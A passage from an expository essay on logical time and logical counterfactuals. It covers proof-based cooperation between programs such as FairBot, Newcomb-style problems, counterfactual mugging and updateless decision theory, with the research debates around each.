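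The program removes the infinite regress and the incentive to defect at the end, but the programmer still has to choose the starting action. Oesterheld wrote "cooperate" in the first line. With "defect" there instead, two copies would always defect.

### Almost anything can happen

Treating one-shot games as repeated also has a drawback, because it allows many different equilibria. In game theory, a folk theorem describes the many outcomes that players can sustain by threatening to punish anyone who departs from them. Moshe Tennenholtz proved one in 2004 for programs that read each other's code. He showed that an equilibrium can produce any combination of average payoffs that the players' strategies can achieve, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player can guarantee itself $1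 by defecting.

Mutual cooperation satisfies the condition, but so do much worse outcomes. In an example from Filan's interview, one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. With these payoffs, the first gets $3.40 on average and the second $1.80. The second accepts this because the first would otherwise always defect. Both players could also cooperate only 1% of the time and get $1.02 each. The only impossible outcomes are those that leave someone with less than $1, such as when one player always cooperates and the other always defects.

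Demski regards this as a serious problem, because the theory then gives players little guidance. A player in a repeated game has to learn from the other player and also teach it, as tit for tat does by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. It is hard to say how a rational player should combine the two. The commitment race also returns. Kokotajlo pointed out that a player who can make its threats logically earlier than the other's can choose which of the many equilibria they end up in.

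A reader of Demski's post asked whether the players could learn from repeated play without remembering individual rounds. Such players would gradually form beliefs about how often an opponent makes each move, but could not reward or punish any particular move. Demski replied that players with no memory at all cannot learn, and that the learning method itself can contain a strategy. In chicken, for instance, a learning method could have a player go straight for a while to see whether the other player learns to swerve, and then go straight forever. The proposal does not rule this out, so forbidding players to remember rounds does not turn the repeated game into a one-shot game.

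Another participant still thought the proposal was partly right. An agent might calculate exactly what its opponent does but refuse to look at some aspects of the result, and so stay partly in the logical past. Players could limit their memories in many such ways, which would replace well-defined games with what the participant called a huge mess. He or she thought this mess looked more like logical time.

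### Predictions that form a loop

So far, one player has come before the other or both have built up their choices from simpler versions. Two programs can also try to predict each other's actual choices. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* (2024) lists four ways in which information can flow between two decisions, A and B:

- Neither depends on the other, as in an ordinary simultaneous game.
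- B can depend on A.
- A can depend on B.
- Each can depend on the other, which makes a loop.

An acyclic order can represent the first three but not the fourth. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) showed that a loop can still have a definite result. Its program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though one might expect them to wait for each other forever, or to fail to find a proof and defect. Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves P, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

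The same reasoning led the five-and-ten agent to take $5. In both cases, a proof of the sentence would make it true. The result is good here because the sentence is about cooperation. FairBot is also safe from exploitation, since it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other player cooperates.

The original FairBot checks infinitely many proofs, but Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem that gives the same result for programs that check proofs only up to length k, if k is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues verified this with the proof checker Lean in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

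FairBot has no step zero, but someone must still choose its default action, the one it takes when it finds no proof. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* compares it with RaifBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. RaifBot sounds more generous, but two RaifBots defect against each other, by the same argument that makes two FairBots cooperate, with the actions swapped. Oesterheld observes that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic, so each pair takes whichever action its programs try to prove. Two FairBots or two RaifBots therefore do not take their default action, whereas the default determined the outcome for the players who copied each other step by step.

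Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when bounded versions of these two programs play each other. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the bounded FairBot turns it into the bounded RaifBot. In their proof system, making the same exchange in a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. One program's search therefore succeeds exactly when the other's does, so they take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and RaifBot must cooperate. Both searches fail, even though the statements they try to prove are true.

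Some loops have no stable solution. ContrarianBot defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. Suppose PA proved that ContrarianBot cooperates with itself. ContrarianBot would then defect, and PA would have proved something false. So PA cannot prove this, the search fails, and ContrarianBot does cooperate with itself. If we read "cooperate" as "swerve" and "defect" as "go straight", ContrarianBot plays chicken sensibly. It goes straight against a driver who provably swerves, and swerves against one who is committed to going straight. Two ContrarianBots both swerve and get 0, because neither can prove that the other will swerve.

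A statement such as "my output is 0 if and only if my output is 1" is worse, because no output satisfies it. No predictor can always give a definite, correct answer about such a program. One alternative is an oracle that answers at random in such cases, with probabilities consistent with how the program responds.

### Whether the loops are real

Nash equilibrium seems to place each player after the other in logical time, since each player's strategy has to be a best reply to the other's. Demski left open whether such loops are a fault in game theory or a feature of logical time. They are a fault if logical time cannot contain loops. But accurate prediction may be a kind of time travel in logic, in which case an order without loops leaves out something real.

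*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* objects that Nash equilibrium is not this kind of loop. In an ordinary simultaneous game, a player in equilibrium would not want to change her action if she learned the other player's, but she has not learned it. A FairBot, however, chooses its action because of what it has proved about the other player. The post contrasts this with compositional game theory, which builds large games from smaller ones using diagrams of information flow. These diagrams let consequences flow back to the players, but do not let two decisions depend directly on each other. Including a pair of FairBots requires a separate component to make the predictions, such as a proof search, which will sometimes fail.

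The same method removes the loop from the computation. A bounded FairBot reads its opponent's code, not its output, checks a finite list of possible proofs and then acts, so one can list every step of both programs in order. But in that order, neither action comes after the other. If Ann intervenes on her FairBot's action to make it defect, Bob's FairBot still cooperates, and defecting seems to bring her an extra $1. If she had submitted different code, though, Bob's FairBot would have read that code and might have defected. An acyclic order can show how Bob's action depends on Ann's code, but not the dependence between the two actions that makes the case look like a loop.

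One could put both actions at a single node, as with the two calculators. This is natural for identical programs but harder to justify for two FairBots with different proof limits, which can also cooperate. The case for real loops is strongest when the programs differ like this and their actions still seem to depend on each other.

### Do the players have reason to share an order?

The dying traveller and the face-reading driver come from a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying. The driver decides first in clock time, but in logical time the driver's forecast comes after the traveller's decision about whether to pay, so a traveller who will not pay stays in the desert. Demski traces the forecast to an even earlier logical fact, the general connection between people's expressions and their behaviour, which the driver has learned from experience.

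Daniel Demski, the commenter who recalled this example, pointed out that the traveller will have time to think during the ride. Thinking can carry him further into the logical future, where he may decide not to pay. So he has to show the driver that he has already finished thinking about the decision, even though by the clock he has not yet made it.

This would be easier if the two had worked through the same imagined sequence of earlier rides and knew it. The traveller could then mention a trivial detail from it, as someone might to prove they remember a real event. Daniel Demski doubted that players could always share such a sequence or would always have a reason to.

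In the hitchhiker's case, a traveller who means to pay and a driver who wants the money both gain from an accurate forecast. Players in the prisoner's dilemma also gain if they agree on where to start. When Ann and Bob did not agree, they exploited each other in turn. In chicken, each player prefers an order that puts its own choice first, and they crash if each acts on its preferred order.

Cooper and colleagues show more exactly how a shared order helps. In one of their games, player 1 has to punish whichever of players 2 and 3 defects first. With Oesterheld's program, player 1 can simulate only one of them at a time. If it sees player 2 defect, it doesn't know whom to punish, because player 2 may only have been punishing player 3 for defecting earlier. In the improved programs, each player first determines which time step it is on and then simulates all the others at earlier steps. If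 all the players can read the same sequence of random numbers, they can use it as a common clock, and these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than it could secure alone. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based programs can sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

Players do not always need a common clock, however. Suppose one program cooperates if it can prove "if this program cooperates, its opponent cooperates too". Oesterheld's program either cooperates at once or copies its opponent, so the first program can easily prove this when the two play each other. Both programs therefore cooperate. One searches for a proof and the other runs a random number of simulations, so they share no sequence of steps, but each can still establish how the other's choice depends on its own.

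## From an order to an intervention: what is still missing

Suppose everyone agreed on an order in which each logical fact comes after the facts it depends on. To work out what would happen if it chose differently, an agent would still need to know how each fact depends on the earlier ones, and what to do about earlier facts it already knows.

### One order, several sets of effects

Take three facts A, B and C, in that order and all true, and set B to false. A stays true because it comes earlier. What happens to C depends on the rule that produces it:

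| Rule for C | Actual values of A, B, C | Values after setting B to false |
|---|---|---|
| C copies B | true, true, true | true, false, false |
| C copies A | true, true, true | true, false, true |

Both rules respect the order, and both fit the actual values. In Newcomb's problem, A could be "the agent's score for taking only the opaque box is positive", B "the agent takes only that box" and C "the box is full". If the predictor runs the agent's program and reads its output, C copies B, and making the agent take both boxes empties the opaque one. If the predictor stops the program early and reads the score, C copies A, so the box stays full and taking both earns $1,000 more.

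A complete rule for C gives C a value for each of the four combinations of A and B. The actual values determine only one, so eight rules fit the facts, and four of them make C false when A is true and B is false. With n earlier facts there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the actual values still determine only one. This is why Eisenstat wanted each node of a causal network to carry a full table of counterfactuals.

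For the grill, one can fill in such a table by experiment, turning the igniter off and watching the flame, but nobody can rerun arithmetic with a different B. One could study many similar agents to see whether the box follows the score or the choice. However, if every agent takes one box exactly when its score is positive, A and B always agree and the cases cannot separate the two rules. Adding agents that act against their scores would separate them, but one would then have to decide which of these agents shows what would have happened to the original one.

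A method of calculation can supply the missing rule. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. In ordinary long multiplication, the last digit of the answer comes from 3 × 3, so the answer changes from 39 to 38. In binary, one adds 1101 and 11010 to get 100111, which is 39. No step uses 3 × 3, so the answer stays the same. The reply was "Which 3*3?", because one can change the fact only where it has a definite place in some program. Many programs compute 13 × 3, and arithmetic gives no reason to choose one over the others.

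### Whose order it is

If the rules come from programs, the order may be specific to whoever runs them. Eisenstat found it absurd that one of two unrelated products should come before the other, but admitted that this might seem absurd partly because we lack the tools to find out whether it does. The existing tools also seemed unsuitable. They treat a fact as early if it is easy to settle, or if it depends on little and much depends on it, but a fact can have some of these properties without the others.

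Satanove preferred to read the order instead as describing how a reasoner learns theorems. On that reading, the two products have an order for each person who works them out, and a reasoner who is slow at addition has a different order, so the objection about delaying sums no longer counts against the order.

Learning one fact before another does not make the second depend on the first. A student who looks up an answer at the back of the book learns it before the steps that lead to it, yet changing a step can still change the answer. This would be impossible if facts could influence only what the student learned later.

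An agent is in the student's position whenever it learns an outcome before it chooses. Eisenstat tried to state how such an agent goes wrong by knowing too much, but each attempt failed on some other example. The agent seems to need to suppose things it knows are false. Its counterfactuals then depend on more than its probabilities, and Eisenstat thought explaining them would take a richer idea of what an agent is. Eisenstat also suspected that the choice between "subjective" and "objective" was too crude and that the answer might be a third option.

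### A full box in plain view

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees $1,000 in a small box and $1,000,000 in a large one. A perfect predictor fills the large box if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full.

If the order follows what the agent has learned, the contents come before the choice. With the large box full and its contents held fixed, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000, so the agent takes both. But the predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so an agent that reasons this way gets $1,000. The agent would have ruled out taking both if it had decided before looking.

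One can instead place the box's contents after the choice in the logical order, since the predictor's forecast depends on how the agent would choose. But then an agent that sees the million can deduce that it will take one box, which leaves only one choice consistent with what it knows.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) proposes that the agent imagine forgetting both its decision and the contents of the box, then compare the agents it might be. Those who take one box find the million, and those who take both find the large box empty. This requires the predictor to know what a two-boxer would do on seeing a full box, although no two-boxer ever sees one. The post proposes that the predictor run the agent's program on an input describing a full box, since the program can respond to that input even if the situation cannot arise.

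Deciding how much to forget is harder. Suppose taking one box leads to a further choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and taking both leads to a choice between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten that it wants money cannot tell what it would end up with in either case. The post recommends choosing a policy for all three decisions together. But forgetting does not replace the table of effects, because the agent needs a causal model from the start to know which facts to forget along with its decision.

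### A digit that does not depend on the choice

A better order helps with the transparent boxes because their contents depend on what the agent would do, but it makes no difference in counterfactual mugging. In the logical version from *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a perfect predictor called Omega computes the 10,000th decimal digit of π and finds that it is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid in the even case.

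The digit comes before the choice in any sensible order, and intervening on the choice leaves the digit at 8. Paying costs $100 and brings nothing, so an agent that holds the known past fixed refuses. But before it knew the digit, the agent would have given even and odd equal chances. A policy of paying was then worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and refusing was worth nothing, so the agent would have ruled out refusing.

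An updateless agent pays, because it still judges policies by the probabilities it had before it learned the digit. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for this by considering an agent that writes a successor. The agent cannot compute the digit, but its successor will be able to, and the agent receives whatever the successor wins or loses. Choosing whether the successor should pay is therefore the same as choosing whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An agent willing to bet on digits of π would write a successor that pays. If it wants to act the way it would want its successor to act, it must pay too, even when the digit has become as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. The post calls this startling, because the agent keeps making sacrifices for worlds it knows are impossible.

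In a related problem, Omega asks for $100 whether the digit is odd or even, and gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid in the other case. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 in the actual world, while one that always refuses gains nothing. But paying still looks like a loss of $100 if the digit and the prediction are held fixed.

In 2016, Benson-Tilsen asked Eisenstat what would happen to a causal network of logical facts as the agent learned more of them. Eisenstat answered that the agent would update its probabilities, as with any such network, and had suggested that one could add a choice of whole strategies on top. Benson-Tilsen objected that an agent that updates this way is inconsistent over time, because before it learns the digit it wants to pay the mugger, and afterwards it refuses. Eisenstat agreed, and conceded that adding strategies does not work for logical uncertainty.

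The reason is that ordinary probability theory gives the agent no earlier state of uncertainty about the digit to return to. An agent can recall what it believed before a physical coin landed, but if its probabilities are consistent with all of logic, they assign probability 1 to the digit's true value from the start. To pay the mugger, the agent has to make its choice from a state in which it has not yet worked out the consequences of what it knows, such as that of a logical inductor on an early day.

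### What Omega has to work out

Omega also has to evaluate a logical counterfactual. If the digit is odd, Omega must find out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* has Omega replace the part of the agent's code that checks the digit with the opposite result, then run the rest. It is clear what to replace when the code contains one visible check. A commenter objected that in general there is no objective answer, because the result depends on how Omega's own program finds the part to replace. An agent that knew the method could rewrite its code to get the answer it wanted.

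*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt to give logical statements a "quality" instead of a probability. The quality of a complete theory is the chance that it passes a randomly chosen test of consistency, and a statement gets the quality of the best theory that contains it. The attempt ran into the same problem, because Omega still had to know what the agent would do if a digit of π were different. In the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, one commenter suggested that Omega should accept whichever conclusion has the shorter proof, which is the idea behind Garrabrant's later conjecture. Another commenter asked why an agent should lose money just because a digit has a short proof.

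It is especially unclear how Omega would edit a logical inductor's calculations. The inductor's traders may compute the same digit by different formulas, estimate it by random sampling or run the calculation in encrypted code. If Omega changes only the calculations it recognizes, the inductor may still get the true digit from the others. The agent's reward then depends on how it happens to calculate the digit.

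One version of the problem avoids editing, because all of Omega's estimates are ordinary probabilities under uncertainty. At first, nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about the digit. Omega estimates the probability p that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit is odd. Once everyone can compute the digit, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability p if it is even and asks for $1 if it is odd. For an agent that Omega correctly expects to pay, the arrangement is worth $4.50 in advance, but once the digit turns out to be odd, paying is a loss. So the conflict between the agent's earlier and later selves does not come only from a badly defined counterfactual.

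A comment in *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* moves the uncertainty from mathematics to Omega's choice of question. The first digit of an enormous power is 1 about 30% of the time, while the digits of π are spread evenly, so the probability depends on which kind of question Omega tends to ask. The agent can then use ordinary probabilities, but it has to guess why Omega asked this question.

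### How far back to stand

An updateless agent must choose from the standpoint of some earlier state, and it is hard to decide which one. Policy selection had the same difficulty in deciding which early day of the inductor to use. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), about updateless decision theory (UDT), argues that an agent that chooses from too early a state cannot learn. Suppose Omega returns every week, forever, and asks for another $100 because of the same digit. By the original probabilities, paying is worth $4,950 every week, so the agent never stops paying. Demski expects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

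In a second example, the agent's early beliefs gave a 50% chance to living in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse muggings of this kind. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent refuses to pay Omega even when it knows that it is on Earth. An agent that can learn about many kinds of world has to start with beliefs that take many strange worlds seriously, and any of these could affect its choices in the same way.

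Demski considers a compromise in which the agent always chooses from an earlier state, but that state moves forward without limit. The agent eventually takes every fact into account, so it stops paying for the old digit. If the state moves slowly enough, the agent can still learn to pay when Omega uses a new digit each time. An obvious objection is that the early self would disapprove of this plan and try to prevent its later selves from updating. Demski answers that an agent with poor early beliefs has reason not to trust them. He does not claim to know when an agent should keep or give up its early beliefs.

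In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, proved a simple one. They assume that an agent's expected payoff depends only on how it behaves, not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. Every policy that includes self-modification can then be matched by one without it that leads to the same behavior, and so the same payoff. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

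Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and leaves later selves nothing to decide. For agents that choose one action at a time, they must also assume that the agent has no trouble coordinating with itself. Both theorems take the agent's early beliefs as given, so neither helps to choose those beliefs.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, recalled in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that the theory once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once. It left other problems unsolved, and nobody knew then how long they would stay open.

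### Counterfactuals as beliefs

Some researchers have tried to do without an objective order. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski compares counterfactuals with probabilities. The founders of probability theory found rules for any reasonable set of beliefs without first having to work out the correct probability of every event. One such rule is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Similarly, Demski lets agents disagree about counterfactuals and looks for rules that their beliefs should follow.

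In the most permissive version, the main rule is that if B is true, and A would hold if B were true, then A is true. An agent using this version can cross the bridge in Troll Bridge, because a proof that crossing brings −10 does not determine what the agent believes would happen if it crossed. But the agent may also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Demski thinks this version is too permissive.

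His argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts although they guarantee a loss. Suppose the small box holds $1 and the large one $10 or nothing, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. Because it believes its choice cannot affect the contents, it thinks taking one box would bring $5 on average. But if it learned that it was going to take one box, it would expect $10. A bookmaker offers it a certificate that pays the agent's winnings minus $5 if it takes one box, and is void otherwise. The agent sees a half chance of a certificate worth $5, so it values the certificate at $2.50 and buys it for 20 cents.

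At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the certificate back for 10 cents. When the agent considers taking one box, it now expects to win $5, so the certificate seems worthless. When it considers taking both, the certificate is void. The agent therefore sells in either case and loses 10 cents. *Extracting money from causal decision theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a related argument.

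Demski concludes that the outcome an agent thinks an action would have should match the outcome it would expect on learning that it was going to take that action. But the bookmaker can exploit a difference only if the agent gives the action some chance. Demski accepts this limit and replies that realistic agents are rarely certain of what they will do. Still, the argument doesn't apply to an agent that is certain it will not take the $5, which is the case that made logical counterfactuals seem necessary.

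Experience may not correct such beliefs either. After the agent takes one box and finds $10, it can conclude that taking both would have brought $11, and no observation refutes this because it did not take both. If the agent's beliefs come from a logical inductor, traders who know better may never profit from their knowledge. Demski wanted rules that bring the two kinds of expectation together over time. He did not want them to agree in every hypothetical case, because that would bring back the failure in Troll Bridge. He had not constructed such a theory in 2021, and he left transparent boxes and counterfactual mugging to a future account of updatelessness about logic.

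### Supposing only what one does not know to be false

A stricter rule, called the "epistemic criterion" and introduced earlier with the example of supposing that 3871 is prime, lets an agent suppose only what it does not explicitly know to be false. An agent knows a fact explicitly if it has the answer itself or can get it with negligible effort. Having a program that would compute the answer is not enough. A decision procedure can therefore consider several possible outputs for itself until it reaches its decision, and the criterion's author claims that logical decision theories need no other suppositions.

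The transparent boxes remain a problem for this claim. The criterion also leaves open what follows from a supposition that it allows. In Eisenstat's first counterexample, the agent does not know its action while it searches for proofs, so the criterion allows it to suppose that it takes action 1. PA still proves that the payoff would then be 0, by reasoning backward from the action to the search. The agent can suppose an action because it has not yet found a contradiction, but this does not tell it what effects the action would have.

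### Different actions, different source code

Jessica Taylor gives two other proposals in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020). One, which she calls counterfactual nonrealism, says there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. While the agent is uncertain of its action, it can use ordinary "if … then" statements about what each action guarantees. Once it knows its action, every such statement about the other actions is trivially true. Taylor points out that this makes it hard for one agent to judge another's decision, since an observer who has worked out the decision has no useful conditionals left about the alternatives. The agent can also become certain of an action too early and take it for that reason, as in the five-and-ten problem.

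At the time, Taylor preferred the other proposal, which she called policy-dependent source code. Suppose a robot learns that its code is A, takes action X, and wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. Since A always returns X in that situation, Taylor concludes that if the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code, say B, and would have seen B when it looked. This world is consistent, so the principle of explosion causes no problem. But the supposition changes the past, since the programmers must have written B, and an intervention was supposed to leave earlier facts unchanged.

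Demski objected that the resulting worlds could be very unlike our own. Suppose that going left has always brought $10 and going right $5. To consider going right, the agent has to imagine programs that go right after the same history. Demski imagines a series of them, in which program N goes right once it has made at least N choices and has gone right in no more than 1/N of them. If one in ten of these programs is in a world with much higher rewards, the agent will probably find one of those by about N = 10. It then goes right to be that program, and does so again whenever the share of its choices that were right falls to about a tenth. It may therefore never learn to go left more than 90% of the time.

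Taylor replied that the usual logical counterfactual is even stranger, because it requires a program that maximizes its payoff to choose the obviously worse option. Demski found the proposal more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail in the way he had described. One could limit the damage by making the smallest possible change to the code, an exception that returns Y in this one situation. Taylor regarded this as one form of her proposal but warned that a troll could punish agents for such special cases. She later said that policy-dependent source code works less well than she thought when she wrote the post.

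In January 2026, a commenter on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* pointed out that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids logical counterfactuals in another way. Its agents are unsure which universe they inhabit and which policy they are running. To consider an action, an agent updates on taking it, which makes universes where it acts differently less probable. This method needs no order among logical facts, but the agent treats its own action as evidence, so it can again reason backward from the action to its causes. And once an agent is certain of its own policy, it no longer considers any universe possible in which it acts differently.
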